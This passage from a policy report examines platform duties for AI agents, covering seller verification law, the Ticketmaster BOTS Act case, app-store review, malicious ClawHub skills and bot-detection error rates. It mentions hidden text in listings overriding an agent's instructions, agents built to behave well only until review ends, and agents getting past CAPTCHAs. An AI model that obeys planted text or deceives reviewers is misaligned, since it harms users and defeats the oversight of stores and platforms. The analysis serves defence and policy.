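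American law offers weaker support. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the Ninth Circuit allowed parents to sue over a Snapchat feature that displayed a user's speed and allegedly encouraged reckless driving. Section 230 did not apply, because the claim concerned Snap's product and not anyone's post. Someone whose agent leaked her address could try the same argument. The platform would reply that the harm came from a stranger's post, which Section 230 covers.

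A critic might say that every comment box is a design choice too, so the argument would cover too much. It does need a limit, and a reasonable one would depend on whether the platform could foresee the harm and how much precautions would cost. Researchers have repeatedly shown that agents obey hidden text, so harm from it is foreseeable, and capping the audience of a new account's posts is a cheap precaution. It would be much harder to blame a platform for a harm that nobody had seen before or that it could prevent only by closing.

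### Privacy, mistakes and small services

To find agents that work together, a platform must analyse how everyone behaves and link accounts that their owners may want to keep apart. A woman hiding from an abusive ex-husband, for example, may have good reason to keep a second account. The platform can reduce the risk of exposing such people by hiding the links from most staff, deleting them quickly and acting only on groups far larger than one person would plausibly run. It can't remove the risk, because the analysis doesn't work without the links. The EU also bans general monitoring duties, and nobody has settled how much routine analysis of accounts a regulator may demand under Article 35.

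The more serious objection is that platforms will make mistakes. Suppose 100,000 of a network's 10 million accounts belong to coordinated campaigns. A detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of honest accounts will flag 90,000 campaign accounts and 99,000 honest ones. That may be acceptable if flagged accounts face a phone check, but not if they are suspended. Residents who copy a charity's template letter about the park will also look coordinated, though they are entitled to coordinate. Reed and colleagues add that platforms' AI moderators could come to make the same mistakes about which speech to restrict, so that a person silenced on one network would probably be silenced on others.

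The objection that this duty burdens small services is easier to answer in the EU, because Articles 34 and 35 apply only to platforms with more than 45 million users. But the threshold leaves gaps. LSE Law (2023) listed GitHub, where an agent published its attack on the matplotlib maintainer, among the platforms below the threshold. Operators can also move their agents to smaller networks if the largest ones monitor them too closely.

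Britain's Act has no such threshold and relies on proportionality instead. A provider's duties depend on the risks its assessment finds, including how severe the harm could be, and on its size and "capacity", which the *Online Safety Act 2023* defines as its financial resources and technical expertise. Carnegie UK's *Revised Online Safety Bill* (2021), a proposed redraft of the bill that became the Act, listed much the same factors. Weighing risk as well as size makes sense for agents, because a site with three staff and a million agents may be dangerous despite its small size. A volunteer forum can't analyse networks of accounts, but it can hold a newcomer's first few posts for approval and switch off automated posting by default.

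## The view that marketplaces and app stores must check before they admit

Supporters of this view want marketplaces to check sellers and app stores to check software before admitting them, as some forums hold a newcomer's first posts for approval. They argue that a marketplace that keeps 15% of every sale can afford to find out who its sellers are, and that a store that takes a commission on apps can afford to inspect them.

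The best argument for checking sellers before admitting them is that a seller has good reason to hand over his passport and bank details when he wants to open a shop, but none once he has taken buyers' money and left. Buyers can't do this checking themselves because they see little more than a shop's name and star rating.

These checks mostly burden honest newcomers, who have to wait for approval and give up some privacy so that the platform can stop a few crooks. A hobbyist who sells three grinders a year may decide that selling there isn't worth the trouble. Lawmakers have therefore aimed the checks at businesses, or at people who sell a lot.

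### Identifying the seller

Before a business can trade on a marketplace in the EU, Article 30 of the Digital Services Act requires the marketplace to collect the business's contact details, payment account, trade registration and a copy of an identity document, according to *The Digital Services Act*, a guide from Ireland's consumer regulator, the CCPC. The seller must also promise to offer only lawful goods. As Prighter's copy of the text shows, the marketplace must then make "best efforts" to assess whether the information is reliable and complete, using free official databases or documents from the seller. The seller is liable for the information's accuracy, so a marketplace that finds a match for a company number has probably done enough, even if a skilled forger deceived it.

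Article 31 also requires marketplaces to check the goods. They must give sellers a place to identify their products and supply any legally required safety labelling, and must make best efforts to check that sellers have done so before listing the products. After listing them, marketplaces must make reasonable efforts to check at random whether any appear as illegal in official databases.

The US INFORM Consumers Act, in force since June 2023, allows marketplaces to admit sellers first and check them later. It applies to "high-volume" sellers, who make at least 200 sales of new or unused goods on one marketplace and take at least $5,000 within a 12-month period. According to FTC guidance, the marketplace then has ten days to collect the seller's bank, tax and contact details and another ten to verify them. If the seller takes $20,000 a year or more, buyers must be able to see the seller's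 name, address and a way to make contact, with some exceptions for people who work from home. If a seller withholds information, the marketplace must send a notice and suspend the seller if they haven't complied within ten days.

There has been little enforcement. The FTC brought its first case in September 2025, against the shopping site Temu, which agreed to pay $2 million. Wiley Rein's *Amidst Scrutiny Of E-Commerce Platforms, FTC Brings First INFORM Consumers Act Case* (2025) explains that the FTC accused Temu of hiding sellers' details behind vague links and failing to give shoppers a proper way to report suspicious activity. The FTC did not accuse Temu of failing to verify any sellers, so we can learn little from the case about whether marketplaces verify sellers well.

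### When an agent runs the shop

Suppose the grinder seller hands his whole shop to an agent, which writes the listings, changes prices overnight and answers customers. Neither law requires the marketplace to ask about this. Both require it to identify the person or company behind the shop, and an agent can't stand in for that person because it has no passport or tax number. If the agent invents a safety certificate, buyers and regulators still know whom to pursue. But nobody has checked whether the agent is likely to invent one, and neither law covers how it sets prices.

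Answering customers is less straightforward. The INFORM Act requires larger sellers' contact details to allow "direct, unhindered communication" with the seller. An agent that replies at once and can arrange a refund arguably meets this requirement better than an unread mailbox, but an agent that keeps apologising without passing the complaint on does not. A sensible test would be whether complaints reach someone who can fix the problem, which the marketplace could check by sending a few itself.

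Agents also make the American thresholds easier to dodge. At $80 a grinder, a shop can sell 199 of them, worth $15,920, and remain one sale short of "high-volume". Fifty such shops could sell 9,950 grinders for $796,000 without the marketplace having to verify any of the shops. Running 50 shops used to take staff, but an agent can now do most of their work. A shop that sells 200 grinders on its first morning could still trade for up to 20 days before the marketplace's deadline to verify it.

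The EU's rule has no sales threshold, so it would apply to all 50 shops if the seller is trading as a business. He could still move to a marketplace that counts as a small or micro enterprise, because the trader checks don't apply there.

A marketplace could add its own questions at sign-up, such as which agent the seller uses and whether that agent can issue refunds. Melcher and colleagues expect that platforms will hesitate to admit agents whose developers cannot show adequate guardrails. They suggest that developers test agents under simulated pressure before release. A marketplace could ask to see the test results, though a small seller who bought an agent from a large company may be unable to get them.

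### Ticketmaster and its brokers

Ticketing has had a law of this kind for ten years, and a pending case may show how broadly it applies. The Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016, or BOTS Act, prohibits getting around the technical measures that enforce a ticket issuer's posted limits or ordering rules. It also prohibits selling a ticket obtained that way if the seller took part in the purchase, could control it, or knew or should have known how the ticket was obtained.

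Despite its name, the Act applies whether or not the buyer uses a bot. A Maryland court held in April 2026 that it "unambiguously applies to 'any person'", according to Music Business Worldwide's *Live Nation says court ruling against ticket broker supports the company's bid*. If Maria's agent buys her four tickets under a limit of eight, nobody has broken the Act. If an agent opens ten accounts to buy 80 tickets, its operator has probably broken the Act, just as if paid staff had done the same.

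Most cases have been against brokers. In July 2026 the Georgia broker Elite Events and Tickets had to pay $300,000 to settle one (Sicurella, *Georgia firm faces FTC fine for reselling tickets to Megan Moroney, Metallica*, 2026). In October the Justice Department and the FTC sued the San Diego broker REPS & Co. over 18.5 million tickets, 7,624 of them for one Beyoncé show (Stereogum, *DOJ Sues Scalper For Illegally Buying 18.5M Tickets*, 2026).

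In September 2025, the FTC and seven states sued the platform itself, Ticketmaster, along with its parent company, Live Nation. They allege that Ticketmaster advertised strict ticket limits while letting brokers exceed them, then collected fees again when the brokers resold the tickets on its site. An internal review found that five brokers controlled 6,345 accounts and had bought 246,407 tickets to 2,594 events, or about 95 tickets an event. Five buyers who each kept to a limit of eight could have bought only 40 tickets an event.

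The complaint also describes TradeDesk, Ticketmaster's software for brokers, which gathers the tickets from a broker's many accounts in one place. The FTC argues that this made the excess purchases obvious to Ticketmaster before it resold the tickets. According to Alston & Bird (2025), the FTC alleges that in 2021 the companies decided against a stronger check, outside identity verification, because, in the words of internal documents, it was "too effective".

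Live Nation's main legal defence is that it only provides a platform, so the brokers are the sellers. The FTC replies in its *Plaintiffs' Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026) that Ticketmaster takes the buyer's money, doesn't name the broker, cancels the original ticket and issues a new one. It also points out that in July 2025 Live Nation itself urged the FTC to enforce this part of the Act against other resale platforms. The FTC also rejects the argument that brokers can't have circumvented limits if Ticketmaster let them through, because in its view the Act protects the limits that fans can see, whatever Ticketmaster privately allowed.

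Houghton (2026), in *Live Nation filing calls FTC suit "perversion" of Bots Act*, reports Live Nation's argument that punishing a company whose purchase limits fail may persuade platforms to drop them, since a company that sets no limits can't be liable under the Bots Act. This is a fair criticism of the law but a weaker prediction of what Ticketmaster would do, because artists set the limits and might take their tours elsewhere. Live Nation also says it blocked nearly 260 million bot attempts a day in 2025, but this doesn't address the allegation about the five brokers, whose thousands of accounts Ticketmaster had allegedly already identified.

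On 28 September 2026 a federal judge in California refused to dismiss the suit. Sanchez (2026) explains in *Ticketmaster Faces Legal Challenge from FTC and Florida Over Ticket Pricing* that the judge found the allegations about purchase limits sufficient for the case to continue, but did not decide whether they were true. Live Nation filed an amended answer with 12 defences on 29 October, and on 19 November the FTC and the states asked the judge to strike out ten of them. Houghton (2026) reports in *Live Nation Legal Tracker* that the FTC has proposed a trial in April 2028, while Live Nation wants 2 October 2028.

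Even a complete win for the FTC would not make other marketplaces responsible for everything their sellers do. The BOTS Act covers only tickets, and a marketplace that names the grinder's seller on the listing and the receipt looks less like a seller than Ticketmaster does. But the Act's test would work well for agents if a legislature adopted it. "Should have known" and "could control" are separate grounds for liability, so a platform gains less by keeping poor records. A marketplace that issues keys to agents, sees 200 of them working for one man and keeps taking commission would struggle to defend itself on either ground.

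### What Apple, Google and OpenAI check

The INFORM Act covers only physical goods, so it doesn't apply to app stores. The EU's trader checks do apply to them, and in February 2025 Apple removed apps from its EU stores if their developers hadn't declared whether they were traders. App stores write most of their other rules themselves.

| Store | Before listing | Sharing users' data | Complaints | Removal |
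|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's App Store | Apple reviews every app and update | The app must disclose when it shares personal data with an outside AI company, and get permission first | Apps that carry users' posts or outside chatbots must let people report content | Apple can withdraw the app, but copies already on phones usually keep working |
| Google Play | Google reviews apps and updates | The app must explain, and get consent for, uses of data that people would not expect | Apps that generate content with AI must let users report offensive output without leaving the app | Google can withdraw the app, and its Play Protect scanner can disable or delete harmful copies on phones |
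| OpenAI's store of add-ons for ChatGPT | OpenAI verifies the developer's identity and reviews the add-on | The add-on needs a privacy policy and may request only the data it needs | The developer must give users a support contact | OpenAI can remove an add-on at any time without notice |

Apple's rule about outside AI companies, added in November 2025, would require a small shopping app to tell Maria before sending her order history to the company that supplies its AI model. The rule covers where her data goes, but not what an agent then buys. Google's reporting button is similarly limited. It works for reporting a chatbot's offensive output, but not for reporting that an agent ordered the wrong grinder.

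Google restricts how apps use Android's accessibility interface, which lets software read the screen and press buttons for disabled people. An agent could use this interface to operate any other app on the phone. Google's rules bar ordinary apps from using it to plan and carry out actions on their own. This protects a banking app from a stranger's agent, but it also blocks one of the few ways a small developer could build a general assistant for Android phones.

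OpenAI's rules come closest to treating actions as the risk. They date from December 2025, when OpenAI began taking submissions from outside developers. Developers must mark which of an add-on's functions only read information and which change something, such as by placing an order, so that ChatGPT can ask the user before making a change. To change the add-on's functions, developers must submit it for another review.

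Apple also makes an app's developer responsible for any chatbots and plug-ins the app offers that Apple didn't review. An AI company with thousands of add-ons therefore answers to Apple for software that Apple has never seen. This is reasonable if the company inspects its add-ons properly. Otherwise, Maria may trust an add-on because she got the app from Apple, even though neither company has looked at the add-on closely.

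### The malicious skills on ClawHub

ClawHub shows what can happen when a store hardly checks what it admits. It distributes skills for OpenClaw, the software that runs many of the agents on Moltbook. A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with code, that an agent uses to do a task such as tracking a share price.

On 1 February 2026 the security company Koi published an audit of the 2,857 skills then on ClawHub. Koi judged 341 of them malicious, or about 12%, and linked 335 to what looked like a single campaign. The malicious skills posed as useful tools, including cryptocurrency trackers and video utilities. People who followed their setup instructions installed software that stole saved passwords and cryptocurrency wallet keys. OpenClaw often runs with its owner's access to files and accounts, so a thief could take a great deal at once.

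The skills got in because nobody reviewed them. Anyone whose GitHub account was at least a week old could publish, so the rule would have delayed the seller with 200 accounts by a week. Many listings had professional-looking documentation. The software that did the stealing was mostly outside the skills' own files, so even a cautious user who opened the folder might have felt reassured.

ClawHub first responded by letting signed-in users report skills and hiding any skill that more than three people had reported. This helped only after someone had noticed a problem, and four fake accounts could hide a rival's skill. On 7 February OpenClaw announced that VirusTotal, Google's malware-scanning service, would scan everything on ClawHub. The store would block skills flagged as malicious, put warnings on suspicious ones, and rescan every skill daily. OpenClaw's developers warned that scanning would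 miss some attacks, particularly those that work through ordinary language rather than code.

By mid-February Koi had counted 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700, or about 8%. That share had fallen, but the store had almost quadrupled in size, so users faced more malicious skills than before. Other counts were much lower. Snyk, another security company, confirmed 76 malicious skills among the 3,984 it scanned in early February on ClawHub and a second site. The counts probably differ largely because the companies required different amounts of proof before calling a skill malicious.

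The EU's trader checks would have done little here, because hobbyists who give skills away are not usually traders and the rules exempt very small platforms. But even a basic identity check might have helped, because one campaign apparently supplied 335 of the 341 skills in Koi's first count.

### Why inspection is weaker for agents

When Apple reviews a calculator app, it sees most of what the app will ever do. It can't see as much of what an agent will do, because an agent's behaviour depends partly on instructions that users give it after the review. The same agent that buys a grinder and writes one product review on Maria's instructions will write 200 on the seller's. Testing the agent with a sensible shopping list will tell Apple nothing about how it behaves for the seller.

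The agent also depends on an AI model that usually runs on the developer's servers. The developer can replace that model without changing anything on Maria's phone, so the store has no update to review. Apple and Google both restrict apps from downloading code that changes what the apps do, but those rules largely don't cover a new model on the developer's server or new instructions to it.

Testing also has a statistical limit. If a reviewer runs *n* independent tests and sees no failures, she can be 95% confident only that the agent's failure rate is below about 3/*n*. After 300 clean tests, the rate could still be nearly 1%. If three million people each gave the agent one task a week, that rate would mean almost 30,000 failures a week. Lowering the bound to one in 100,000 would take 300,000 clean tests, and the reviewer would have to start again whenever the developer changed the model.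 The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use, but a developer who wants to deceive the store can build an agent that behaves well until the review is over.

EU law has a version of this problem. Under the AI Act, a "substantial modification" is a change that the developer didn't foresee in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Nannini and colleagues discuss how hard it is to tell when an agent that adapts as it runs has been substantially modified. They conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. Maria's shopping agent isn't normally high-risk, so this conclusion doesn't cover it. An app store could still borrow the idea and require another review when an agent starts doing something the first review didn't cover, such as sending money.

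Inspection is still good at catching software that is malicious from the start, the kind found on ClawHub. It can also establish who the developer is, which remains useful even if the model changes.

### Checking again, limiting permissions and withdrawing

Re-checking works best when something prompts it. Scanning the same skill every day will catch attacks that the scanner has since learned to recognise, but will miss an attack that changes a website the skill's files point to and leaves the files alone. A store could also run the same set of tests on each popular agent every week, unannounced, and compare the results. If an agent that always asked before buying stops asking, the store has a reason to contact the developer, even if there was no update. These weekly tests cost money for each agent, so a store would probably reserve them for agents that can spend money or post in public.

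Permission limits help even when the review misses a malicious skill. A skill that tracks share prices doesn't need to open saved passwords, and if it can't, a malicious version steals much less. Nannini and colleagues stress that the limit has to be enforced outside the AI model. Hidden text in a listing might override an instruction not to spend more than $100, but a payment card with a $100 limit declines a larger purchase even if the text has misled the agent. However, people tire of granting permissions one at a time and may approve everything, and an agent with very few permissions isn't much use.

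Removing a listing stops new installations but leaves existing ones running, so Google's power to disable an app on the phone matters more than its power to delist one. OpenAI can withdraw an add-on more easily, because add-ons work through ChatGPT and it can cut the connection. Withdrawal is harder for ClawHub, whose skills sit on people's own computers. The power to disable software remotely is also dangerous, since a mistake would cut off a legitimate agent for all its users at once, perhaps halfway through a purchase. Platforms where the agent was active can also revoke its credentials, whether or not the store withdraws it.

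People whose passwords have already been stolen need a warning more than they need the skill deleted. The Digital Services Act has a similar rule for marketplaces. A marketplace that learns a business has used it to sell an illegal product must tell everyone who bought the product in the past six months, or post a public notice if it lacks their contact details, according to *Obligations of online marketplace providers* by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. Free skills probably fall outside that rule. A store could follow it voluntarily, but to warn people individually it would have to keep a list of who had installed what, and some people run agents on their own computers to avoid being on such lists.

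## Whether platforms can tell agents from people

A platform often has to recognise agents that do not identify themselves. Researchers can do this quite well in a laboratory, but large networks have missed simple test bots. Outsiders know very little about how often platforms mistake a person for software.

The question "is this account an agent?" often has no good answer, which is part of the difficulty. Maria and her agent, for example, share an account. The marketplace may want to know whether software is making these clicks, whether any human is behind the account, or whether one person runs 200 accounts. A test for one of these may be useless for the others.

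### Few agents announce themselves

Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, reviewed 30 widely used agents. For 21 of them, they found no documentation of the agent telling people by default that it is AI. Seven publish a stable user-agent string and their network addresses, so websites can check them. Six use user-agent strings like Chrome's and connect from home or local addresses. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests.

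These figures come from public documents and correspondence with developers up to the end of 2025, not from tests, so some of the 21 may disclose more than their documentation suggests. Thirteen of the 30 are business workflow products, which may never be used on Maria's marketplace. The index also predates Muse and Dots.

In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, Staufer says that website operators can no longer tell human visitors, legitimate agents and scrapers apart. That seems right for operators who rely on what visitors declare about themselves, but too pessimistic for those who can study visitors' behavior.

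### Test bots on eight networks

*Social Media Bot Policies* (Radivojevic, McAleer and colleagues, 2024) compared eight social networks' written rules with what the networks did about a bot. The researchers, led from the University of Notre Dame, opened the accounts by hand, then used a script to log in through an ordinary browser and post text or pictures made with OpenAI's models. They checked the posts regularly from 10 June to 31 July 2024.

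A post eventually went up and stayed up on all eight networks. LinkedIn bans bots, and X bans automation that bypasses its official interface, but neither platform acted. The Mastodon server asked operators to tick a box for bot accounts and to disclose AI content. The researchers did neither, and no moderator flagged them. TikTok set repeated CAPTCHAs, then missed an unlabelled AI-generated scene of the Cliffs of Moher.

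Meta's networks were the hardest to get past. Facebook and Instagram each suspended three accounts before a fourth stayed active, and Threads, which is tied to Instagram, required the fourth account to confirm a phone number. The researchers suspect that frequent logins led to the suspensions.

The experiment was a weak test of detection, because most posts said only "test" and the bots never replied to anyone. A network has little reason to notice one harmless post. On Reddit, the bot broke no rule and posted in a private community the researchers had created. The results show how easily a bot can get onto a platform, but not how long it would go undetected if it argued about a park or praised a grinder every day.

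Busier accounts have also stayed active. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) describes AI-driven accounts that browsed X for more than three weeks around the 2024 American election, despite obstacles that included temporary locks.

### Thirty thousand purchased accounts

*Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) reports a larger experiment by the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research centre in Riga. Between September and November 2025, the team created 28 accounts and 126 non-political posts, then paid ten commercial sellers for fake likes, comments, shares, views and followers. They traced the engagement to 30,011 accounts. They knew these accounts were inauthentic because they had bought the engagement, whereas researchers who study suspicious accounts usually have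 to guess.

| Platform | Fake accounts removed after five weeks | Fake engagement still there after four weeks | Attempt to create accounts automatically |
|---|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | 96% | 70% | Failed, because registration requires the mobile app |
| X | 82% | 43% | Worked, with extra steps such as CAPTCHAs |
| YouTube | 55% | 56% | Worked |
| Bluesky | 55% | 100% | Bluesky suspended the accounts at once |
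| Facebook | 39% | 79% | Facebook suspended the accounts at once |
| Instagram | 22% | 84% | Worked, with extra steps such as CAPTCHAs |
| TikTok | 4% | 68% or 83% (the authors give both) | Worked |

The platforms removed 50% of the fake accounts on average, up from 13% in 2024. That average counts every platform equally and falls to 43% without VKontakte, a Russian network. VKontakte deleted nearly all the fake accounts but left 70% of their engagement in place.

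Manipulation stayed cheap. A fake account cost from less than one euro cent on Instagram to about 72 cents on VKontakte, and €10 bought 156,000 views on X.

Reporting the accounts helped little. Five days after the team reported a sample of them, no platform had removed more than a quarter, and X had removed 2.5%. TikTok cleared the fake activity from posts that the team sent it directly but left similar activity on the others, so it could evidently act once someone else had found the activity.

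Ordinary users may not be good at choosing whom to report, either. *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?* (2026) examined requests to Botometer, a public service that scores how likely an X account is to be a bot. People mainly checked ordinary, established accounts that posted about politics in English, rather than new ones. The accounts they checked were more likely than comparable accounts to stop posting, so their suspicions may have had some basis, but people also leave X for many other reasons.

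Most of the accounts in the NATO centre's experiment were spam bots, which are much cruder than an agent that can hold a conversation. Cyabra, a company that analysed fake accounts for the centre, found that newer fake accounts join real discussions and write comments that suit the post they appear under. The centre's team also set up software that wrote and published posts on all the platforms without further human help. A platform that misses spam bots will probably do worse against agents like these.

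Neither experiment measured how often networks mistook people for agents, so a network could have ranked first by suspending half its users without the table showing those mistakes.

### Recognising an agent by how it browses

Newer tests have used real agents, though on websites the researchers built. For *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) sent six agents early that year to sites protected by common defences, including CAPTCHAs and Cloudflare's free tools. Two of the agents, OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome, got past every defence when they ran a particular Anthropic model.

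The same researchers could still tell the visitors apart by combining technical traces from the network connection and the browser. They correctly identified the source of 99.3% of visits as a human, a particular agent or an older automation tool. "Stealth" settings often made agents easier to spot, because they produced combinations of traces that are rare in ordinary browsers. But all the human visits came from the researchers' own two laptops, while a real marketplace gets visits from millions of devices.

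In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) compared a broader human sample of 56 students with seven agents, including Comet and ChatGPT Agent. Each booked a flight, shopped and wrote in a forum, and each agent did about 1,000 runs. The students typed far more slowly and less evenly than the agents. They also moved the pointer along continuous paths, while the agents' pointers jumped straight to the target.

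A classifier that combined this behaviour with browser details made no mistakes on the sessions held back for testing. Cloudflare's free tools fully blocked only one of the seven agents, Manus, probably because it identifies itself.

The classifier did worse on tasks it hadn't been trained on. Wang and colleagues trained it on two tasks and tested it on the third. They used a score that combines missed and false detections, where 1 is perfect. When the classifier used only behaviour, its score fell from almost 1 to between 0.63 and 0.80. Adding browser details raised it to between 0.93 and 0.97. A new website or a redesigned agent could cause a similar drop.

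Students are also easy to tell from software. Someone who dictates text, uses voice control or lets a password manager fill in a form may enter a whole field without pressing a key. A marketplace that treated missing keystrokes as proof of an agent would shut out some disabled customers and, unlike researchers in a laboratory, might not discover the mistake.

Both methods also require a browser to watch. They don't reveal who wrote a review that Maria pasted in herself.

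### How many suspended accounts belong to people

Suppose a network has *N* accounts and a share *p* of them belong to agents. Its detector catches a share *d* of the agents and wrongly flags a share *f* of the people. If the network suspends every flagged account, it suspends *dpN* agents and *f*(1 − *p*)*N* people. The share of suspended accounts that belong to people is therefore

*f*(1 − *p*) ÷ [*f*(1 − *p*) + *dp*].

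Take a network with a million accounts and a detector that catches 80% of agents and wrongly flags 1% of people.

| Share of accounts that are agents | Agents suspended | People suspended | People as a share of all suspensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 800 | 9,990 | 93% |
| 1% | 8,000 | 9,900 | 55% |
| 5% | 40,000 | 9,500 | 19% |
| 20% | 160,000 | 8,000 | 5% |
| 50% | 400,000 | 5,000 | 1% |

As agents become more common, a flag becomes much better evidence that an account is an agent, mainly because there are more agents to catch. But the number of people the network suspends by mistake falls only from 9,990 to 8,000 as agents grow from 0.1% to 20% of accounts.

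Real error rates may be far higher than 1%. *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (2026) reports that a detector based on a language model found 61.5% of the bots in an older set of Twitter accounts, and that 72.9% of the accounts it flagged were bots. These figures and its overall accuracy of 66.9% imply that it wrongly flagged about 27% of the humans. Most of the flagged accounts were still bots because bots made up just over half the set. With the same error rates on a network where 1% of accounts are agents, about 98% of the accounts it flagged would belong to people.

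A classifier with a perfect laboratory score can still make many mistakes in use. Wang and colleagues tested theirs on about 109 human sessions. By the same rule that applies to clean tests of an app, a test of that size with no errors would rule out only false-alarm rates above about 2.75%. At that rate, a network with a million accounts, 1% of them run by agents, would suspend about 27,000 people to catch, at best, 10,000 agents. The real rate may be much lower, but confirming that would require testing more human sessions.

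Simulations can make detection look even better. In *When AI Agents Collude Online* (2025), an AI monitor on a simulated network caught 74.5% of the malicious accounts and flagged no innocent ones. But the innocent users were also AI models, which probably behaved more alike than real people do.

A network can reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence, but it will then miss more agents. If a detector caught only half the agents but wrongly flagged just one person in 10,000, the network with 1% agents would suspend 5,000 agents and 99 people. That detector would be much better suited to automatic suspension than the one in the table.

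The arithmetic also assumes that every agent should be suspended, which will become less true as personal agents spread. Suppose 20% of accounts are agents and 90% of those agents, like Maria's, do nothing wrong. The detector in the table would suspend 16,000 harmful agents, 144,000 harmless ones and 8,000 people. More than 90% of the suspended accounts would have done no harm, even though 95% would be correctly identified as agents. Platforms therefore have a reason to label or rate-limit an account they detect as an agent, but detection alone is a poor reason to suspend it.

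### Checking for a human instead

A network can also ask suspected bot accounts to show that a human is behind them. Hutchinson (2026), in *X adds liveness check to counter bots*, reports that X began doing this in October. When X's systems flag an account as a possible bot, X asks the user to record a selfie video or to use Face ID or Touch ID, Apple's face and fingerprint checks. X also plans to let people wave a hand at the camera.

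If nobody has fooled the check, passing it shows that a living person was present at that moment. It doesn't show who writes the account's posts at other times, or that the person has only one account. The seller could wave at his camera 200 times. To catch him, X would have to compare hands or faces across accounts, which would be far more intrusive than the check itself.

Like a phone check, it makes false alarms less harmful than suspension would. But in the example with 1% agents, if 5% of the 9,900 people wrongly flagged could not or would not pass, 495 would still lose their accounts.

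Reddit checks accounts that behave like software, and one way to pass is with a passkey, a sign-in key stored on a device that the owner unlocks with a face, a fingerprint or a PIN. A passkey reveals very little about the user, but it is weak proof because one person can own several devices and unlock each of them many times.

World ID, from a company that OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman co-founded, tries to prove that each person registers only once. A device called an Orb photographs a person's irises and converts the pattern into a code. If no one has already registered with a matching code, the person gets a credential on their phone. When a network requests the credential, the phone sends a cryptographic proof that its owner is registered, without revealing who they are. The proof can include a number that stays the same for that person on that network but differs elsewhere, so the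 network can refuse them a second account but cannot use the number to track them on other sites.

In 2024 Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues proposed a more general version called personhood credentials. An issuer would give each person at most one credential, and neither the issuer nor the websites could trace how the person used it. A government could issue them based on existing identity documents, so nobody would need an iris scan. If a network accepted five issuers, the seller could obtain up to five credentials, far fewer than 200.

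How private these systems are depends on their design and on whether people trust whoever runs them. With Face ID, X learns only that the phone recognised its owner, while with a selfie video, X or its contractor receives a picture. If iris data leaks, a person cannot change their iris as they would a password. Spain's data protection authority ordered World to stop collecting iris data in March 2024, and in 2025 a Kenyan court ordered it to delete data.

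Every method also excludes some people. The World Bank estimates that roughly 800 million people have no official proof of identity. Many people live far from an Orb, and older phones may lack a face or fingerprint reader. X began testing a $1 annual fee for new users in New Zealand and the Philippines in 2023, but fees reduce access for people in poorer communities, as Radivojevic and colleagues point out. A network could reduce these harms by accepting several kinds of proof and letting people read without any.

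### Lending a verified account to an agent

None of these checks stops a person from passing and then handing the account to software. The seller could pay 200 people $5 each to do this, for a total of $1,000. At the prices the NATO centre found, 200 fake Instagram accounts would cost less than €2. The check would therefore deter a lot of cheap spam, but probably not a government or a property company with a valuable site. Repeating the check at random times would make borrowed accounts more expensive to use, because the lender would have to stay available, but it would also interrupt honest users.

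Lending credentials to agents is already common inside companies. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a survey in which only 21.9% of organisations gave agents their own identities, while 45.6% ran them on shared access keys and the rest let them use credentials meant for humans. Staff who work this way may see nothing wrong with letting an agent use a verified social media account.

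If X asks Maria to prove that she is human, she passes honestly, because she is the person behind the account, and her agent goes back to posting. Her proof gives X what it needs to enforce a limit of one account per person or to find someone to answer for a post. It doesn't help X decide whether to label a post as written by an agent, because the agent still wrote it. Proof of personhood can therefore replace the detection of agents for some duties, but not for disclosure.

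A better arrangement would let Maria lend her credential openly. Her agent could have its own labelled account, with proof that a unique person is behind it, and the network could count all her agents towards a single limit. Honest operators would also have less reason to hide. The seller might still lie, but each lie would require another person's credential.

Posts on Moltbook, a social network built for AI agents, were supposed to come from agents, but humans could steer them. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) tried to separate human influence from the agents' own behaviour by comparing activity before and after the site reset every agent's credentials, which forced owners to reconnect their agents by hand. If it takes a chance event like that to see how much humans steer the accounts, a "human" badge on an ordinary network can't show who wrote each post.

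### Measurements that would settle the dispute

The most useful evidence would come from independent testers who run three sets of accounts at once: harmful agents in a controlled setting, honest personal agents, and human volunteers. The platform would agree to the test but would not know which accounts were part of it. The volunteers should include newcomers, people who use assistive software and people writing in a second language, since a low average error rate can hide a high rate for a small group. If none of 3,000 volunteers lost an account, the testers could be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate for people like them was below about 0.1%.

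The testers would have to repeat the work as agents change. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) warns that standard benchmarks inflate detectors' scores because they draw training and test accounts at random from the same data. It recommends training detectors on older data and testing them on newer data, and training them on one network and testing them on another. It also warns that a detector that learns from its own earlier decisions may reinforce its mistakes and so suppress legitimate minority voices.

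Platforms' rules often forbid test accounts, so regulators may have to authorise them. Few platforms seem eager to help. When the NATO centre asked the seven networks about its findings, only TikTok replied.

Platforms could publish much of the rest themselves. The Digital Services Act already requires them to report indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation, but readers can learn almost nothing about agents from one figure for all moderation. A useful report would list accounts flagged as automated separately and give the numbers suspended, appealed and restored. The number restored would be only a minimum count of mistakes, because many people never appeal.

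X's liveness check could supply some of the missing numbers. If X also sent the check to a random sample of accounts it did not suspect, it could compare the two groups' pass rates. A high pass rate among suspected accounts would suggest that X was flagging many people, or that many agents had a human ready to help. To tell which, X could invite a small sample of those who passed to explain how they use their accounts, and promise not to suspend anyone for the answer.

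## Whether telling people they face an agent protects them

Supporters of labels assume that hidden agents do harm and that disclosure reduces it. Either claim could be true without the other. People might find an agent just as persuasive once they know what it is, or labels might be effective against a harm that is very small to begin with.

### The Zurich experiment

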